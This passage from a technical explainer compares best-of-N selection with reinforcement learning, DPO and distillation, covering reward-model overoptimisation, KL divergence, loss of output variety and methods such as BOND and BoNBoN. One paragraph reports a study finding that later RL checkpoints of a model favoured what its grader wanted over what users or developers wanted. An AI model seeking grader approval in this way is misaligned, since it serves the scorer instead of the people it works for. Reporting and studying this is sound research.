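This gain peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, compared with four times for best-of-N. (The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the base model, where it implies an infinite slope.)

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to reach overoptimisation. Each training step changes a model that earlier steps have already changed. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-N it grows only with the logarithm of N.

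Best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-N, but its gold score peaked higher. Best-of-N's low KL divergence is therefore not evidence that it gives better answers.

The KL penalty gave little protection in these experiments. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect on true quality was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

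Overoptimisation also occurs without a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarisation. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the training data. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

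A DPO model's accuracy at ordering preference pairs barely predicted how good its summaries were. Developers therefore have to judge the answers it generates during training, just as they have to check the answers that best-of-N selects.

In the scaling experiment by Aouad and colleagues, exponential tilting gave almost the same pattern as best-of-N. This suggests that best-of-N and the ideal result of KL-regularised training benefit similarly from more data. But the researchers calculated the tilted distribution by reweighting 8,192 answers already drawn from the base model, without training a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that an actual training run would reach that ideal.

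Wahi calculated a small example in which selection and tilting failed in similar ways. The base model had five possible answers with an average true reward of 0.31. When the scorer overrated two rare, poor answers, best-of-N reached a true reward of 0.68 at N = 8 and then fell towards 0.10. Tilting reached 0.67, then fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. When the scorer instead overrated the most common answer, which was worthless, both methods made results worse from the start.

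### Why equal KL divergence does not mean equal behaviour

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed but not which behaviours changed. Best-of-64 has a divergence of about 3.17 nats and can return the earlier example's once-in-a-million dangerous answer at most 64 times in a million. A trained model with the same divergence could give that answer 27% of the time, with the probabilities of all other answers reduced in proportion.

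The average over prompts can hide even larger changes. A trained model might be identical to the base model on 99% of prompts and differ by 317 nats on the rest, and the average would still be 3.17 nats. Under best-of-N, the divergence is at most 3.17 nats on every prompt.

Gui and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their BoNBoN paper. Models trained with DPO and IPO needed nearly twice the average answer length to match BoNBoN's win rate, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect this change well. The divergence is difficult to estimate for long texts from a limited sample, and training that penalises the estimate may exploit its errors. Developers should measure length, refusals and other traits directly when they compare a trained model with best-of-N.

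### Finding rare answers

Selection works only if a good answer appears among the N draws. If the base model produces a good answer once in 10,000 draws, a pool of 64 contains one 0.6% of the time, and it takes about 6,900 draws to have an even chance of getting one. Training can make good answers common.

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own attempts, so it gets no direct signal from a solution that never appears among them. Supervised fine-tuning can instead use answers written by people or stronger models.

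Such answers can be very valuable. In the earlier comparison by Chung and colleagues, the mathematics model trained on another model's reasoning did about as well with 2 samples as the original model did with 256.

Seamus, Raman and colleagues, in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, compare supervised fine-tuning and best-of-N mathematically on the simplified task of generating strings of bits. When the class of models they train includes one that gives the desired answers, fine-tuning does better, because longer answers slow its learning less. When the class contains no such model, the better method depends on how learning fails.

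A developer can therefore start by testing the base model's coverage. If good answers often appear in a pool of practical size, selection may be enough.

### Less variety after training

Training often makes a model's answers less varied, which reduces the benefit of sampling more of them. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that reinforcement learning from human feedback generalised better to new inputs than supervised fine-tuning, but substantially reduced the variety of outputs.

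The earlier formula for the quality of the winner, μ + ρ·σ·c(N), shows how a narrower spread reduces the gain from selection. Suppose the base model's answers have an average quality of 5.0 and a spread of 1.0, and training raises the average to 5.5 but halves the spread. The reward model's correlation with quality is 0.5 in both cases. With one draw, the trained model is half a point better on average. The two are equal at about N = 28, and at N = 64 the base model leads by 6.17 to 6.09.

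Newer studies suggest such crossovers can happen. Chung and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which reinforcement learning helped at small N, but the trained models fell behind at larger N. A crossover is not inevitable, however. In the GRPO experiment described earlier, training raised the best-of-30 score considerably even though it made the pools much less varied.

Developers can restore some of the lost variety. Chung and colleagues fine-tuned their less varied mathematics model on the first 512 tokens of solutions, 90% of which came from the more varied original model. The fine-tuned model reached 80% accuracy with 32 samples, where its predecessor needed 256. The highest accuracy rose only from 80.8% to 81.0%, so the benefit was mainly a smaller N. These figures come from majority voting, and selection with a learned reward model might benefit less.

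### Reversibility and generalisation

Selection is easy to undo. The developer can switch it off, lower N or replace the scorer, and the next request will use the new settings. The developer can also keep every candidate and its score to see why a bad answer won. A change to the weights is harder to inspect, and undoing it means restoring an earlier version of the model or training again.

Selection at inference protects only the requests that pass through the selector. Anyone who downloads the weights, or any product that calls the model directly, gets the model without the selector. In a long agent task, a selector that checks only the final report has no effect on the actions that came before it.

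Training affects every use of the model, including uses the developer did not foresee, which is an advantage if the intended behaviour generalises. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, trained summarisation models on Reddit posts about relationships and tested them on posts about other subjects. Most of the methods did about as well on the new subjects. That is encouraging, but summarising another kind of Reddit post is a much smaller change than moving from conversation to operating a computer.

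Bad behaviour can generalise too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted, which suggests that training had taught the model to seek the grader's approval, not just to do the tasks well.

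Best-of-N cannot teach the base model to exploit the scorer, because the model receives no feedback from the scorer. The method can still select answers that exploit it. Habits from earlier training also remain, so if the model has already learned to please graders, many of its candidates may do so.

For safety, selection suits a rule that is new or likely to change, if the developer controls all access to the model. Training is necessary when the behaviour has to persist without a selector. Developers can use both, but safe answers from a product with a selector do not show that the underlying model is safe.

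### Training a model to imitate its own best-of-N answers

A developer can try to get the quality of best-of-N from a single draw by training the model to match the best-of-N distribution, π₀(y)·N·uᴺ⁻¹.

The simplest method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on best-of-N winners. Gui and colleagues found that this improved the model only marginally, and Amini and colleagues also got poor results from it. With enough data, the model would match the best-of-N distribution, but it trains only on the winning answer to each prompt and learns nothing about what was wrong with the others.

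BOND, by Sessa and colleagues, combines two measures of the distance between the trained model and best-of-N. Forward KL divergence averages over best-of-N's answers, so it penalises the model for missing them, and reducing it amounts to fine-tuning on them. Backward KL divergence averages over the trained model's answers, so it penalises those that best-of-N would rarely return. Reducing it amounts to reinforcement learning with the logarithm of an answer's score rank as the reward.

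In a summarisation test with N = 8, an equal mixture of the two brought the model close to best-of-N by both measures. It raised score ranks about as much as backward divergence alone did, and more than fine-tuning on winners did.

The practical version, J-BOND, works in small steps and compares the model with an "anchor", a slowly changing copy of itself.

1. Draw one answer from the model and two from the anchor, and score all three.
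2. Train the model to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers.
3. Give the model's own answer a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both of the anchor's answers, and 0 otherwise. Use this reward, with a KL penalty, for reinforcement learning.
4. Move the anchor's weights slightly towards the model's, and repeat.

The value −ln 16 makes the reward correct on average for a median answer. A median answer loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4 = ln 0.5, the logarithm of its rank.

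On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached higher reward-model scores at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did at any of four penalty strengths. This shows that J-BOND optimises the proxy efficiently, but it does not show that true quality improved. Google used J-BOND to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

The process has no natural stopping point. Each round that perfectly imitates best-of-2 doubles the effective N, so ten such rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024. Sessa and colleagues present this as a way to reach a large N without drawing large pools, but they acknowledge that too large an N causes overoptimisation. Developers therefore need to measure true quality to decide when to stop.

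BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, learns from the best and worst of N answers. Its loss has one term that makes the best answer more likely and another that sets how strongly the model should favour the best answer over the worst. Under exact best-of-N, the log-probability gap between the two grows, relative to the base model, by an average of

(N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

which is about 18.2 nats for N = 8. Using this value avoids a search for the right penalty strength. Without the first term, the model can widen the gap by making both answers less likely, and in practice this moved probability towards very long answers.

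Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It achieved high win rates, around 85% in one dialogue comparison, and changed response length much less than DPO or IPO did. The exact best-of-8 distribution would win 88.9% of comparisons. The experiments used an off-the-shelf reward model as the ground truth, so they test how well the model imitates selection, but not what happens when the scorer is wrong.

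Amini and colleagues reduce only the backward divergence. Before training, they estimate score ranks by drawing extra answers from the base model. In their sentiment experiment, drawing 32 answers per prompt took ten minutes on one GPU and gave competitive results. Training then takes about as long as ordinary PPO, and raising N does not require more samples.

The experiment compared several methods for writing positive film reviews, varying the strength of each. The table shows what share of the points with the best available trade-offs against KL divergence came from each training method.

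| Training method | Best trade-offs for win rate | Best trade-offs for average score |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Actual best-of-N did better than all the methods that train the model. It also did best on Reddit summaries at N = 100, where a separate, larger reward model judged the results. Variational best-of-N came closest. It clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and performed similarly at higher ones. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at the lower temperatures.

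BoNBoN and variational best-of-N each did best in tests run by their own inventors, so the ranking of these methods is uncertain. Imitation may not preserve all of the gain from selection, so the break-even calculation must use the measured quality of the trained model, or the smallest N at which best-of-N matches the trained model.

### How distillation preserves and compounds errors

A model that imitated best-of-N perfectly would copy the scorer's mistakes along with its good choices. In the earlier example of invented quotations, a perfect imitation of best-of-64 would invent them in 6.2% of single draws. Replacing the scorer would fix later best-of-N runs on the original model, but the distilled model would still invent quotations at the same rate.

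A neural network trained to approximate best-of-N can introduce new errors by imitating it imperfectly. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the original model, but this limit does not apply to the trained network. The network may also generalize what it learned to prompts on which nobody ran best-of-N.

Using the same scorer again after distillation compounds its errors. If a model perfectly imitates best-of-64, applying best-of-64 to it is equivalent to applying best-of-4,096 to the original model, and would return an invented quotation 98% of the time. A developer who looked only at the second stage might think the selection was moderate, because the pool there is only 64 answers.

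A cap on N has to cover both training and inference. Suppose tests on the base model show that quality falls beyond N = 16. If the developer distils best-of-4 into the model, later selection with the same scorer can use at most best-of-4, because the two values of N multiply. This rule is exact only if the trained model imitates best-of-4 perfectly, so the developer still has to draw and label a new pool of answers from that model.

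Using a different scorer at the second stage can avoid this pattern. If it ranked answers with invented quotations no higher or lower than other answers, selection would leave their rate at 6.2%. Best-of-64 would almost eliminate them if the scorer always ranked them last. But a second reward model trained on the same comparisons may make the same errors as the first, so an exact check or a separately built judge is safer.

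The same concern applies to selection after reinforcement learning or DPO. Training has already pushed the model towards answers that appeared to be preferred in the data, and selecting with a reward model trained on the same data pushes further in that direction.

### Training a model for use with selection

Ordinary training optimizes the average quality of a model's answers. If the developer plans to return the best of N answers, a model with more varied answers but a lower average may serve users better.

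With an exact checker, a problem that the model solves on a share s of draws has a 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ chance of a solution in the pool. The benefit of a small increase in s is therefore proportional to

N · (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹

At N = 32, raising s from 2% to 3% increases the chance that at least one draw succeeds from 48% to 62%. Raising s from 50% to 51% makes almost no difference, because at least one of the 32 draws nearly always succeeds already. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the two increases equal weight, while training for best-of-N gives much more weight to the one on the harder problem.

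Chow and colleagues developed supervised and reinforcement-learning methods based on this idea. This selection-aware training raised Gemma 2B's pass@32 on the MATH benchmark from 60.0% to 67.0%. When a learned reward model chose among the 32 answers, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, so the reward model still often failed to choose a correct answer when one was available. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, pass@16 rose from 61.6% to 67.1%.

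Their general reinforcement-learning method can also make the model less likely to produce wrong answers that the reward model selects. During training, the reward model chooses an answer, but the true reward, such as whether the answer is correct, determines how the weights change, so training penalizes wrong answers that are selected. The method requires a source of true reward during training and many samples when N is large.

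*InfAlign* (2024) keeps the usual KL-regularised training but changes the reward. It replaces each raw score with its rank among the base model's answers, then transforms the rank to suit the inference procedure. Training on the untransformed rank is optimal for win rate when users receive a single sampled answer. Giving extra weight to the top ranks makes sense for best-of-N, since one excellent candidate may be enough. However, this also increases the influence of the highest scores, where the reward model may be least reliable.

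A model trained this way depends on its selector. If the developer later reduces N to 1 to save money, users will receive single draws, which the model was not trained to make good. The developer should test the model with and without selection before deployment.

### Circumstances that favour each choice

| Circumstance | Better choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few requests, or a small N is enough | Best-of-N | Savings at inference would not cover the cost of training |
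| Preferences or rules change often | Best-of-N | A new scorer takes effect at once |
| Good answers are common in the pool, and the scorer passes checks at the planned N | Best-of-N | The model already has the ability, and the change is easy to reverse |
| Heavy traffic and a stable goal | Reinforcement learning, or distillation of best-of-N | Each request needs only one answer |
| Many comparisons but no separate reward model | DPO, with regular checks of generated answers | It trains directly on the comparisons |
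| Good answers are too rare for N draws to find | Fine-tuning on answers from people or a stronger model | Selection cannot return an answer that never appears |
| People will use the model without the selector | Training, followed by tests of single answers | The behaviour has to be in the weights |
| An exact checker and a budget for several attempts | Selection-aware training, then best-of-N | Training can concentrate on problems that single draws rarely solve |
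| A trained model needs better answers on a few important requests | Best-of-N after training, with a separately built scorer | Extra computation goes only where it is worth the cost, and errors are less likely to compound |
| The scorer's top-ranked answers are worse than average | Neither, until the developer repairs the scorer | Both methods would make its mistakes more common |
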